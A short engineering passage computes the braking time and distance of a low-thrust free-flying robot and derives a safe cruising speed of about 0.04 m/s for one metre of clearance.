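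The robot also needs room to stop. A 60 kg free-flyer with 0.15 N of thrust, moving at 0.2 m/s, takes 80 seconds and eight metres to brake. It may already have travelled three metres before the alarm. To fit both distances into one metre of clearance, it would have to stay below about 0.04 m/s until its first manoeuvres have tested the model at full thrust.
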